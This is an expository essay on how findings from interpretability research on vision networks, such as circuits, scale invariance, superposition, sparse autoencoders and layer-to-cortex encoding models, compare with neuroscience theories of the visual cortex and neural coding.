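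The same article describes a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and many of its units are devoted to them. Some of these units form two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other at each step. Later units are excited by both pathways, so they respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". Serre and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for viewpoint, with detectors for single views followed by a detector for all of them.

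The network did not need two pathways to tolerate a turn of the head, since a unit that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would tolerate it too. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced anything more elaborate. The arrangement of parts matters within the pathways, where units for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. When the pathways join, the excitatory regions extend in opposite directions from the centre, which brings the snouts to the same point.

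Most of this account comes from reading the larger weights, and many smaller ones remain unexplained. The researchers also found more direct routes, bypassing both pathways, by which parts of a head influence the later units. They planned to test the circuit by editing its weights but had not yet done so, and without that test nobody knows how much the network relies on the circuit to recognize dogs.

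### Where these circuits depart from HMAX

Units in InceptionV1 both match and pool by computing a weighted sum and setting negative results to zero. This differs only modestly from HMAX's matching formula. Serre and colleagues allow a weighted sum followed by a squashing function as an alternative to that formula, and found that it performed similarly on most of their tests. Real simple cells also sum their inputs roughly linearly, according to *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative*, a 2025 paper on models of receptive fields.

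Whether a sum can replace a maximum in pooling depends on how many alternatives are active at once. The pathways in the dog circuit inhibit each other, which tends to leave only one active, so the sum stays close to the maximum when there is one dog. Evidence for both directions at the same place could weaken the response, but it would not affect a maximum. In HMAX, a weighted sum was preferred for combining detectors as specific as those for single views of an object, because unrelated things rarely activate several of them together.

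The inhibition itself is a larger departure. The fuller equations of Serre and colleagues dampen all responses by dividing each unit's response by the total activity of its inputs, but they do not make two particular alternatives, such as left and right, inhibit each other.

InceptionV1 also does not keep the two operations separate. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) catalogues families of units that detect rotated, flipped or recoloured copies of one feature. It calls these families equivariant because the matching change to the image shifts activity from one member to another. In some circuits, units that respond regardless of orientation feed a family of oriented units, which the next layer partly merges again, resembling HMAX's alternation. But when curve detectors at every angle feed a circle detector, a single step both assembles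 a whole from its parts and produces a unit whose response doesn't change with rotation, since a circle looks the same at every angle.

After the car detector, the network departs further from HMAX, in which each pattern a layer detects passes to the next layer in its own unit. The network's next layer has no dedicated car unit and instead spreads the car feature over units that mostly detect dogs, an example of superposition.

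### Two sizes added together in ResNet18

Changes in position are the easiest for a convolutional network to tolerate, because it already applies each detector everywhere, while changes in size are harder. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) looked for a mechanism that handles changes in size in an 18-layer image classifier. The classifier's layers are grouped into blocks, and the network adds each block's input to what the block computes. It does this separately for each channel, which is one detector applied at every position. For example, it adds channel 80 of the input to channel 80 of the block's result.

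Longon suggested that the two might be the same feature at different sizes. A detector deeper in the network usually has a larger receptive field, so the input could carry the small version and the block the large one, and their sum would respond to both.

To find such channels, Longon generated two images for each channel, one that most strongly activated it at the input and one that most strongly activated it at the end of the block, before the addition. A channel passed if doubling the size of the first image increased the block's response to it, and if the channel's responses to the two images after the addition were within a factor of 1.5 of each other. In two of the blocks, about 18 per cent of channels passed (23 in one and 46 in the other), including detectors for spots, cylinders and a complex curve. Two other blocks had eight between them, and the rest had none.

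Longon then ablated the channels that passed the checks, replacing their activity with its average, and measured how well the network classified enlarged photographs. He cropped 10 to 50 per cent off each photograph's width and height and stretched the rest to full size, so the strongest enlargement doubled the size of the objects. For comparison, he ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen channels that had failed. A channel might matter for reasons unrelated to size, so in the first block he kept only random sets that did more damage than the selected channels on photographs of normal size. Such sets were rare in the second block, so he relaxed the rule slightly there. Compared with ten random sets in each block, ablating the selected channels did disproportionate damage once the photographs were enlarged. The effect was small but appeared at every enlargement.

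This is better causal evidence than exists for the dog circuit, but it is limited. It links a group of channels to performance on enlarged images, but the checks used synthetic images, and nobody had traced the weights to confirm that the small and large detectors are built alike. In his earlier study of the same network, *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2024), Longon warned that even a stricter set of checks probably let through false positives. He also found that the shortcut mixes the input with the block's result in only some channels. In many others the input passes through almost unchanged, and in others still the block's result replaces it.

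ResNet18 therefore has something like HMAX's pooling over size, but it adds the responses for the two sizes instead of taking their maximum, and it gets them from different depths. In HMAX, a pooling unit draws on matching units of several sizes in the layer directly below. Serre and colleagues included connections that skip stages, because monkeys have them, but suggested that they give later areas access to detail that pooling had removed, which is nearly the opposite of how ResNet18 uses them.

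### Texture and unordered patches

A network can contain a detector for a properly assembled car and still make most of its decisions some other way. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues acknowledge a body of work by sceptics who think networks rely mainly on texture and local structure. They add that people often struggle to say how an object detector differs from a texture detector that correlates with an object.

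Two studies from 2019 did the most to establish the sceptical view. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, chose it about 22 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained the same architecture on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture an unreliable clue, and it chose the shape about 81 per cent of the time.

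In the other study, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built networks called BagNets that score each small patch of an image separately and average the scores, so shuffling the patches would not change the result. With patches 33 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide, the network's top five guesses out of 1,000 labels included the correct one 87.6 per cent of the time. This shows that a network can do well on ImageNet without detecting how the parts fit together, which is half of what the part-whole theories are about. It does not show that parts are unnecessary, because a patch that size can contain an eye or a wheel.

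Newer models choose shape far more often. A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, which Google researchers described in 2023, did so 87 per cent of the time. Imagen, an image generator that researchers adapted into a classifier the same year, reached 99 per cent. Tom Burgert and colleagues (2025) also challenged the older finding, arguing that a forced choice between conflicting cues does not measure how much a network depends on either. They instead suppressed shape, texture and colour separately, and found that the convolutional networks they tested relied mostly on local shape, though newer architectures and training methods reduced this dependence.

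Curve, wheel and snout detectors would supply local shape, so this result fits the circuits in InceptionV1. It is less clear how much older networks use the arrangement of a whole object. The shift towards shape does not favour HMAX. Alternating matching layers with pooling layers, as HMAX does, did not cause the shift, since ResNet-50 made most of it with no change to its architecture and vision transformers do not alternate the two.

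### Designed pooling and learned pooling

Convolutional networks inherited some tolerance of shifts from the Neocognitron, so finding it in them is weak evidence for the theories because it was built in. Some branches of InceptionV1 take the maximum over a neighbourhood, which is HMAX's second formula, and ResNet18 does the same after its first layer. Networks in which every unit can connect to every pixel provide slightly better evidence. According to Olah and colleagues, the first layer of such a network learns the same edge detector many times over, at different positions, angles and sizes. A pooling unit would need these copies, and nobody designed them, but their presence doesn't show that the network pools them.

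The dog-head, complex Gabor and ResNet18 circuits are better tests of the theory because training set their weights. ResNet18's shortcut forces the network to add an earlier signal to a later one, but it does not force the two signals to represent the same feature at two sizes. The cortical scheme also predates the study of these circuits by decades. Its claim that separate detectors for each view later join could have turned out false, and a jumble detector would have counted against it. The theory's account of how detectors combine their inputs is harder to refute, because it allows a maximum, several approximations to a maximum and, for highly specific detectors, a sum.

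Symmetry in the data could instead explain the mirrored pathways. A flipped photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a good classifier should give both versions the same label. Suppose that it does so exactly, and that its behaviour determines its weights except for trivial changes such as the order of the units. Reversing all its filters from left to right gives a network with the same behaviour, which must then be the original with its units reordered. Every unit that prefers left-facing heads must therefore have a counterpart that prefers right-facing ones. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) develops this reasoning into a general theorem, whose condition on the weights is proved for many types of network and conjectured for others. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) shows that the conclusion can fail without such a condition, but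 conjectures that it holds for convolutional networks trained to respect a symmetry.

This account predicts the separate left-facing and right-facing detectors without reference to the brain, and the network has to combine them somewhere if the final label is to be the same whichever way the dog faces. The dog-head circuit is therefore weak evidence for HMAX in particular. Neither account predicts that the two detectors inhibit each other.

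The symmetry argument fits size less well, because the theorem concerns copies within a layer, while the small and large versions of a feature usually sit in different layers. HMAX did not predict that arrangement either. Longon instead uses the network to make a prediction about the brain. If connections that skip cortical areas build tolerance to size in the same way, neurons late in the visual pathway should respond sooner to a small version of their preferred object than to a large one, because the signal for the small version takes the shorter route.

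## One pattern per neuron or many patterns per neuron

InceptionV1's car detector looks like one of Kurzweil's dedicated recognisers, but his theory doesn't account for the next layer, where the car feature shares units with dog features. Neuroscientists had been describing codes in which patterns share neurons for decades, and some had worked out how to decode them.

### Four ways to encode a red triangle

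*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares neural codes using a simple example, in which a group of neurons has to represent four shapes, each in four colours. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each combination, so only one neuron fires for a red triangle.

Horace Barlow's 1972 "neuron doctrine" came close to assigning one pattern to each neuron. Barlow proposed that perception depends on a small number of active neurons among a great many silent ones, and that each high-level neuron stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. A whole scene would still take many such neurons. Kurzweil's scheme is more strictly local, because each recogniser handles one pattern. He estimates that a recogniser contains about 100 neurons, so his theory predicts dedicated groups of neurons rather than dedicated single neurons. This makes little difference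 here, because superposition is incompatible with dedicated groups too.

In a sparse code, each thing activates a few neurons out of many, and each neuron takes part in representing several things. Eight neurons could cover the sixteen combinations, one for each shape and one for each colour, with two active at a time. Olshausen and Field's 1996 algorithm, which learned edge detectors from photographs, looks for a code of this kind. It minimises

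‖x − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

where x is a patch of a photograph, φᵢ is a pattern that the algorithm learns, and aᵢ is how active the neuron for that pattern is. The first term is small when the active patterns add up to the patch. The second term charges for activity, with S(aᵢ) often set to the absolute value of aᵢ, and λ sets the price. The algorithm finds the best activities for each patch and adjusts the patterns slowly over many patches. In 1997 Olshausen and Field used more patterns than a patch has dimensions, and suggested that V1 does the same.

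A dense distributed code is the opposite extreme. Four neurons that are each on or off have 2⁴ = 16 joint states, enough for every combination. But a single neuron's activity then carries little information, and the code fails if a red triangle and a blue square appear together.

A neuron has mixed selectivity if its activity depends on several variables, such as colour and shape. This property does not depend on how many neurons are active. Mixing can be useful when, for example, an animal should respond to red triangles and blue squares, but not to blue triangles or red squares. Suppose one neuron's activity, r, is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and another's, t, is 1 for a triangle and 0 for a square. No weighted sum of r and t can separate the right pairs from the wrong ones. If a third neuron fires only for red triangles, its activity is rt, and the sum 1 − r − t + 2rt is 1 for the right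 pairs and 0 for the wrong ones.

Mattia Rigotti and colleagues found such mixtures in 2013 in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. Many neurons responded to combinations of picture, position in the sequence and task in ways that adding up the separate effects of each could not explain. When the monkeys made mistakes, the variety of these combined responses collapsed, although the researchers could still decode which pictures the monkeys had seen.

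The mixed selectivity Rigotti describes spreads a few variables over more dimensions so that later neurons can draw more distinctions. Superposition does nearly the opposite by representing many features in fewer dimensions, though people often treat mixed selectivity as the biological name for it. A unit that responds to both red things and triangles could be an example of either.

### Concept cells and the units in CLIP

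The best candidates for dedicated neurons come from recordings in people with epilepsy, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. Such neurons, called concept cells, lie in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and receives input from the highest visual areas. Hawkins had put the hippocampus at the top of his hierarchy, so his theory would place the most invariant names in roughly this region.

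These neurons form a sparse code, not a local one, so it would be a mistake to call them grandmother cells. The experimenters could show each patient only about a hundred pictures, and a neuron that responds to one of them probably also responds to many things the patient wasn't shown. Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a typical neuron in this region responds to about half a per cent of the things a person knows, which is 50 to 150 things for someone who recognises 10,000 to 30,000. The neuron famous for responding to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star.

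CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with their captions. Gabriel Goh and colleagues found "multimodal" units in the half of CLIP that processes images. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the word "spider" written in a picture. These units strikingly resemble concept cells, and they also respond to associated people and things. But CLIP's training directly rewarded treating a picture and its written name alike, because both tend to appear with the same captions. CLIP also confuses the two more than people do. When the researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod. Concept cells were recorded in humans before these units were found, but the units can also be predicted from CLIP's training task, without reference to the brain.

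A unit can also seem to respond to fewer features than it does. In one of their small networks, Elhage and colleagues found that many units had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for one or more others. A researcher who collected the inputs that most excited such a unit would see only the main feature. This resembles the problem with the hundred pictures, where the experimenter also sees only a narrow sample of what the cell responds to.

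Broader surveys of units give less support to the idea that each unit recognises one pattern. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts some of them. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that single units in vision models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. In 2020 Mor Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns for each unit they examined in a small language model.

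### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to show why a network might store features this way. A list x holds the strengths of n features, most of them usually zero. The network compresses x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature. To reconstruct the features, the model multiplies h by Wᵀ, which measures how far h points along each direction. It then adds b, a list of adjustable offsets, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′.

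Take three features and two dimensions. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so let them have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. Any two of them then overlap by cos 120° = −0.5. With b set to zero, the features read out as follows:

| Active features | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

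The network reconstructs a single active feature perfectly, because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. It reconstructs two active features at half strength. Three active features cancel out completely, so the output is the same as when no features are active.

Whether sharing dimensions reduces the error depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each of the three features is active with probability p, independently of the others and always at strength 1. Exactly two are active with probability 3p²(1 − p), and the squared error is then 0.5. All three are active with probability p³, and the error is then 3. The average error is therefore 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always guess the average for the third, which gives an average error of p(1 − p). The two averages are equal at p = 1/3. If each feature is active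 a tenth of the time, the average error is 0.0165 with sharing and 0.09 with the alternative. If each is active half the time, sharing gives more than twice the error of the alternative.

Trained networks make the same switch. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two dimensions on five features of unequal importance. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) also describes regular polygons in the toy model for certain numbers of features and dimensions. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), every feature is equally important, but a network may still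 drop some of them even when it stores more features than it has dimensions.

The benefit of superposition depends on the ReLU, because a purely linear network cannot remove the interference. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the ReLU essential for this reason. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the simplest case, in which two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, but any linear readout misses at least half of each feature's variance. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved how much superposition can reduce error when the activation function is an odd power instead of a ReLU. Without superposition, the reduction in error grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.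 With superposition and a cubic function, it grows with the cube of that number, provided the features are numerous and rare enough.

A network can have mixed units without any superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two units, both units respond to both features, even though there are no more features than units. The architecture of a transformer's residual stream doesn't favour any set of axes, so there is little reason to expect a feature to line up with a single coordinate. An activation function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes features more likely to line up with units. Layers with such functions are therefore the fairest place to test whether each unit recognises one pattern, and even there many units are mixed.

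### Unmixing with a tool from neuroscience

If features are rare, it should be possible to recover them from the mixture, and sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do so. An autoencoder takes the activity h of a layer and computes

z = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Dz

where z has many more entries than h. Training adjusts E, c and D to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ, which is Olshausen and Field's objective with network activity in place of the photograph. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and the matching column of D is its direction. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

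In the three-feature example, an autoencoder that has found the right directions turns the mixed activity for the first feature back into 1, 0, 0. With the same weights, two active features come out as 0.5, 0.5, 0, and no choice of E and c gets both cases exactly right in one step. Olshausen and Field's method can do better because it searches for the best activities for each input. If activities cannot be negative, the sparsest exact description of the two-feature mixture is 1, 1, 0, which is correct. Shi and colleagues describe the same gap in general terms. To read back every combination of features, a single linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in the number of features active at once, while a sparse search needs a roughly linear number.

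Elhage and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers run sparse coding in the opposite direction from neuroscientists. Olshausen and Field treated a photograph as the mixture and neurons as its sparse code, whereas interpretability researchers treat a network's units as the mixture and look for a sparse code of features that are not explicit anywhere in the network.

Neuroscientists had also considered something close to this second use. In 2010 Guy Isely, Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer asked how one brain area could send a sparse signal to another through a limited number of fibres. They proposed that the fibres carry a compressed mixture, and showed that a receiving population could learn a sparse code from the mixture alone. Elhage and colleagues mention this general hypothesis and suggest that superposition could support computation as well as transmission. In one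 experiment, their toy networks computed the absolute values of features that shared units, so a brain area might not need to unpack a compressed code fully before using it.

So neuroscience supplied the tool and, twelve years before the toy model, a good part of the idea. The idea was not a prediction about artificial networks, though. It drew on compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that explains when one can recover a sparse signal from few measurements, and that mathematics predicts superposition in any system with many rare features and limited room. Hawkins's theory had also moved away from one pattern per neuron by 2016. *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* argues that a neuron can learn to recognise hundreds of patterns, but most of them only prepare it to fire, so they are contexts for the neuron's response rather than separate meanings.

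The evidence that large networks use superposition is good but indirect. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split a layer of 512 units in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. Gorton's recovery of curve detectors from InceptionV1 also supports superposition. However, an algorithm that rewards sparse features will return sparse features from almost anything. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Finding readable features therefore doesn't establish that the network uses them, and an intervention is needed to show that it does.

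### Why a neuron might keep to one variable

Sharing neurons among many patterns is efficient, yet some neurons and units represent only one pattern. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) explains this with two facts about neurons: firing rates cannot be negative, and firing uses energy.

Suppose two neurons represent two independent factors, s₁ and s₂, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. In the aligned code, each neuron carries one factor. Activity can't be negative, so 1 is added to each factor. Each neuron's mean squared activity is then 4/3, with 1/3 from the factor and 1 from the added constant, and the total for the pair is 8/3.

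Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes one neuron carry (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and the other (s₁ − s₂)/√2. The mean square of each signal is still 1/3, but its lowest value is now −√2, so each neuron needs a boost of √2, which adds 2 to its mean square. The pair's total mean squared activity is then 14/3. Both codes hold the same information, but the aligned code has a lower total because activity can't be negative. If it could, both totals would be 2/3.

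The result depends on which combinations of the factors occur. The rotated code uses more energy because both factors sometimes take extreme values together. If instead |s₁| + |s₂| never exceeds 1, so that the data evenly fill a diamond rather than a square, the aligned code has an energy of 7/3 and the rotated code 4/3, and the best neurons respond to both factors.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in a network that reconstructs its factors linearly, each neuron should carry one factor if and only if the smallest convex shape around the data contains a certain ellipse. The ellipse depends on the factors' lowest values and their correlations. For two uncorrelated factors between −1 and 1, it is a circle of radius 1, which the square contains and the diamond does not. Whittington and Dorrell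 call the requirement "square-ness". It is weaker than independence, since two correlated factors can still get separate neurons if every pairing of their extreme values sometimes occurs. In one test, deleting a single data point changed the best code from separate to mixed.

Dorrell and colleagues then trained nonlinear networks to report which region of an image contained a bright pixel and where in that region it lay. Each hidden unit represented only one of the two answers when the networks had ReLU units and a penalty on activity and weights, but not without those constraints. Removing the corner combinations of region and position from the training data made the units mix the two answers heavily. Removing the combinations along the diagonal did not, although it changed the data more drastically.

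This theory is easier to falsify than Kurzweil's because it specifies when single-purpose units should and should not appear. It also gives another reason for mixed selectivity besides Rigotti's, that mixing can save energy. In the brain, it has so far explained existing recordings rather than predicted new ones. Some experiments had found that grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves, shift their firing towards rewards, and others had found that they don't. The theory attributes the difference to whether position and reward varied freely of each other. *Convex Efficient Coding*, by Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), extends the condition to factors that are already mixed in the input, where the resources that connections require can make the best code more separated or more mixed.

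None of this contradicts superposition. The theorem assumes that neurons outnumber factors and that the network must recover every factor exactly, whereas the toy model has more features than dimensions to represent them. A network can have dedicated units for a few important variables that are nearly always present, such as position, and shared units for thousands of rare ones. Elhage and colleagues saw a version of this in their toy networks, where a unit for one of the most important features tended to represent only that feature.

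The argument should also apply outside cortex, to any system with similar constraints. Artificial neural networks often have them, because engineers adopted ReLU, which prevents negative activity, and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, for their own reasons. Whittington and Dorrell admit that their wider thesis, that a few biological details largely explain which algorithms the brain uses, is "a long way from substantiated", especially in vision, where nobody knows the algorithm.

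### Structure that single units do not show

A rotated code looks disorganised only if you examine one unit at a time. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested this in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They used double dissociation, the standard evidence in neuroscience that two abilities are separate, in which one injury impairs the first ability and spares the second, and another does the reverse.

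Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, on eleven cognitive tasks. They then compared two of the tasks, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks whose units cannot have negative activity, ablating groups of units produced a clear double dissociation, scoring 0.59 on their index. In networks with tanh units, whose activity runs from −1 to 1, ablating units scored 0.00. When they rotated the activity of the same tanh networks to find the best directions and ablated groups of those directions, the score was 0.37, and a more flexible linear map raised it to 0.47. We would expect this contrast from Whittington and Dorrell's argument, though the two kinds of unit also differ in other ways.

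Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained vision models when they separated the content of a picture from its artistic style. In one transformer, sorting whole units into two groups barely separated content from style, but a linear map separated them well. The style directions better predicted human brain activity in V1 and V2, and the content directions better predicted it in higher visual areas. The method trains its map to separate the two, so some separation is unsurprising, but the researchers' controls suggest that the map reveals structure already in the models. In the vision models, they tested the separation by retrieving similar images rather than by ablation, so it is less certain that the models use it.

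Superposition also affects measurements of how similar two networks are, because two networks could learn the same features but combine them differently in their units. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show that if one network has a separate unit for each feature and the other mixes n features equally in each unit, the best-matched units correlate at only 1/√n, or about 0.58 when n is 3.

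*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, derives how superposition affects the most common measures of similarity. If two networks each pack the same n features into m units, in unrelated random ways, two of these measures give a score of about m/(m + n). For 1,000 features in 100 units, the score is 0.09, although the networks represent the same things. Two networks that share only some of their features can even score higher than two that share all of them, if the second pair is more compressed. Real networks may pack their features in related ways, which would make the effect smaller.

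Sparse autoencoders should remove some of this distortion. Longon and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier trained from different random starting points. Matching autoencoder features instead of units raised the similarity of the deep layers. It lowered the similarity of an intermediate layer in one architecture, ResNet50, perhaps because that layer had little superposition to undo and the autoencoder added errors. They also used the features to predict activity in the higher visual cortex of people looking at photographs. For one person, the predictions improved by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for a vision transformer, and the other three people showed similar patterns.

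The features may not be closer to the brain's own code than the units are. The autoencoder might have built useful new features instead of recovering the network's, and the brain scans average over many neurons. Liu and colleagues found higher similarity between features in most of their comparisons of pretrained vision models, but did not test brain recordings. Longon and colleagues say it is uncertain whether brains use superposition.

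## Matching network layers to cortical areas

Neuroscientists, including Longon and colleagues, have used the activity of hundreds of networks to predict brain recordings. The results are the main evidence for expecting a network's layers to match the areas of the cortex in order.

### How an encoding model works

An encoding model predicts brain activity from the activity of a network. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, describe the usual procedure. The researchers show the network the same images that people or monkeys saw during a recording, and store the activity of one layer as a list of numbers, z. They leave the network itself unchanged, whereas Ding and colleagues trained their digital twins on the recordings. They then fit a linear map from z to y, the responses in one brain area, by choosing weights W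 and offsets b that minimise

Σ ‖y − (Wz + b)‖² + α‖W‖²

The sum runs over a training set of images and is small when the map reproduces the responses. The last term penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty the map could fit noise, because a layer often has more units than the experiment has images.

Next, the researchers predict the responses to images held back from the fitting and correlate the predictions with the actual responses. Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because the same image produces a slightly different response each time. Researchers estimate the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, by showing images repeatedly, and they usually divide the raw correlation by it. If the ceiling is 0.5, a raw correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.6. In the eight datasets that Gokce and colleagues used, the average ceiling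 ranged from 0.30 for one set of electrodes on the human scalp to 0.98 for one set in monkey cortex.

The researchers repeat this for every layer and assign each area the layer that predicts it best. Gokce and colleagues pick that layer using only the training set, because picking it with the held-back images would inflate the score. The final score is the network's brain alignment for that area. The order of the layers matches the order of the areas if areas further along the visual pathway are assigned later layers.

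### What a high score leaves open

The scores depend heavily on the linear map. The maps that Gokce and colleagues fitted had 230 million weights on average, and fitting them to more brain data raised the scores more than anything else the team varied. A low score can therefore result from too little brain data rather than a bad network.

A high score means that a linear map can recover an area's responses from the layer. The layer may still have computed its contents in a different way. Suppose a brain and a network both compute the square of a + b, where a and b are independent and vary symmetrically around zero. The brain adds the two numbers and squares the sum. The network first computes a², ab and b², and then adds them up as a² + 2ab + b². With unlimited data and no noise, an encoding model would give these correlations:

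| Brain stage | Network stage 1: a, b | Network stage 2: a², ab, b² | Network stage 3: (a + b)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a, b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: a + b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: (a + b)² | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two brain stages match the network's first stage, and the last brain stage matches the network's later stages. The matches are in the right order and each brain stage's best score is perfect, even though the network never computes a + b and the brain never computes ab.

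### Layers and areas in vision

The stages of HMAX were meant to correspond to visual areas, but it was years before anyone could test the idea on a network that recognised photographs well. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that convolutional networks that recognised objects better also better predicted the responses of neurons in macaque IT cortex. The last layer of their best network predicted IT best, and an intermediate layer predicted V4 best. The same year Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte found that a network trained on labelled photographs accounted for IT better than a range of older models, including HMAX.

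Others used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to extend the result to people. fMRI tracks blood oxygen to within a few millimetres but blurs events over several seconds. Umut Güçlü and Marcel van Gerven reported in 2015 that the best-matching layer became steadily deeper from V1 to higher areas. In 2016 Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues added magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields every few milliseconds but locates their sources only roughly. Early layers matched signals from soon after a picture appeared, and deeper layers matched later signals. In 2017 Michael Eickenberg and colleagues mapped another network's layers across much of the visual cortex and found a similar order.

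If recognising objects well required cortex-like processing, better networks should keep becoming more like the cortex. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested this by training over 600 networks under controlled conditions, varying the architecture, the size and the number of images. They scored each one against recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT in macaques, and against behaviour, meaning which objects primates tend to confuse. With C as training compute in units of 10¹³ operations, the fitted curves were

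brain alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

By these formulas, increasing training compute from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations raises brain alignment from 0.39 to 0.45 and behavioural alignment from 0.30 to 0.54. Brain alignment would never exceed 0.48, however much compute was used. Behavioural alignment has no such limit, although reaching 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, far more than anyone has used to train a model. So networks can make more primate-like mistakes while their activity becomes only slightly more like the primate brain's.

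The networks' architecture explains part of the match. Fully convolutional networks had fairly high brain alignment before training. Vision transformers started lower and needed more training images to reach about the same level. Training improved alignment most for IT and least for V1, as one would expect if small local filters already provide much of what V1 represents. Cichy and colleagues had also tested untrained networks and concluded that the ordered match needed training as well as the right architecture.

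Gokce and colleagues (2026) found the same plateau across monkeys and people, and across electrodes, fMRI, MEG and scalp recordings. CORnet-S, a recurrent network with four stages named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, did well with little training, but transformers could overtake it at larger scales, so its explicitly cortical layout gave it only an early advantage. Training a vision transformer on brain recordings as well as labels raised its average alignment only from 0.529 to 0.535 and lowered its accuracy at naming objects from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent.

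The team also checked whether a network's layers rank in the same order on different datasets. Two human fMRI datasets agreed well, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.89 for early, middle and high visual areas. Between human fMRI and monkey electrode data, the correlation was 0.83 for high areas but only 0.68 for middle areas and 0.54 for early ones. The raw scores agreed better than the rankings did, so the range of depths that suits an area is fairly stable across datasets, but the exact best layer varies.

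Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that successive layers match successive visual areas. Soma Nonaka and colleagues compared 29 networks in 2021 and found that those better at recognising images tended to match the order of visual areas less well. In 2022 Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love translated recorded brain activity into the format of a network layer, substituted it for the layer's own activity and checked whether the network could still name the object. Activity from every region along the visual pathway, including the early ones, worked best in the later layers. They suggested that feedback carries information about the object back to early areas. An experimenter who only correlates brain and network activity could miss this, because early areas also contain plenty of information about edges.

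Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, compared models with the brain without using a fitted map. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue in an fMRI scan, they found the single sparse-autoencoder feature whose activity across thousands of photographs was most similar to the voxel's. The highest similarity for any voxel was 0.76, but the average over voxels was only about 0.24, even with six vision models to choose from. They too report a correspondence between layers and the visual pathway. But in CLIP's vision transformer, abstract information already formed in the early layers, and the later layers carried both low-level and abstract information.

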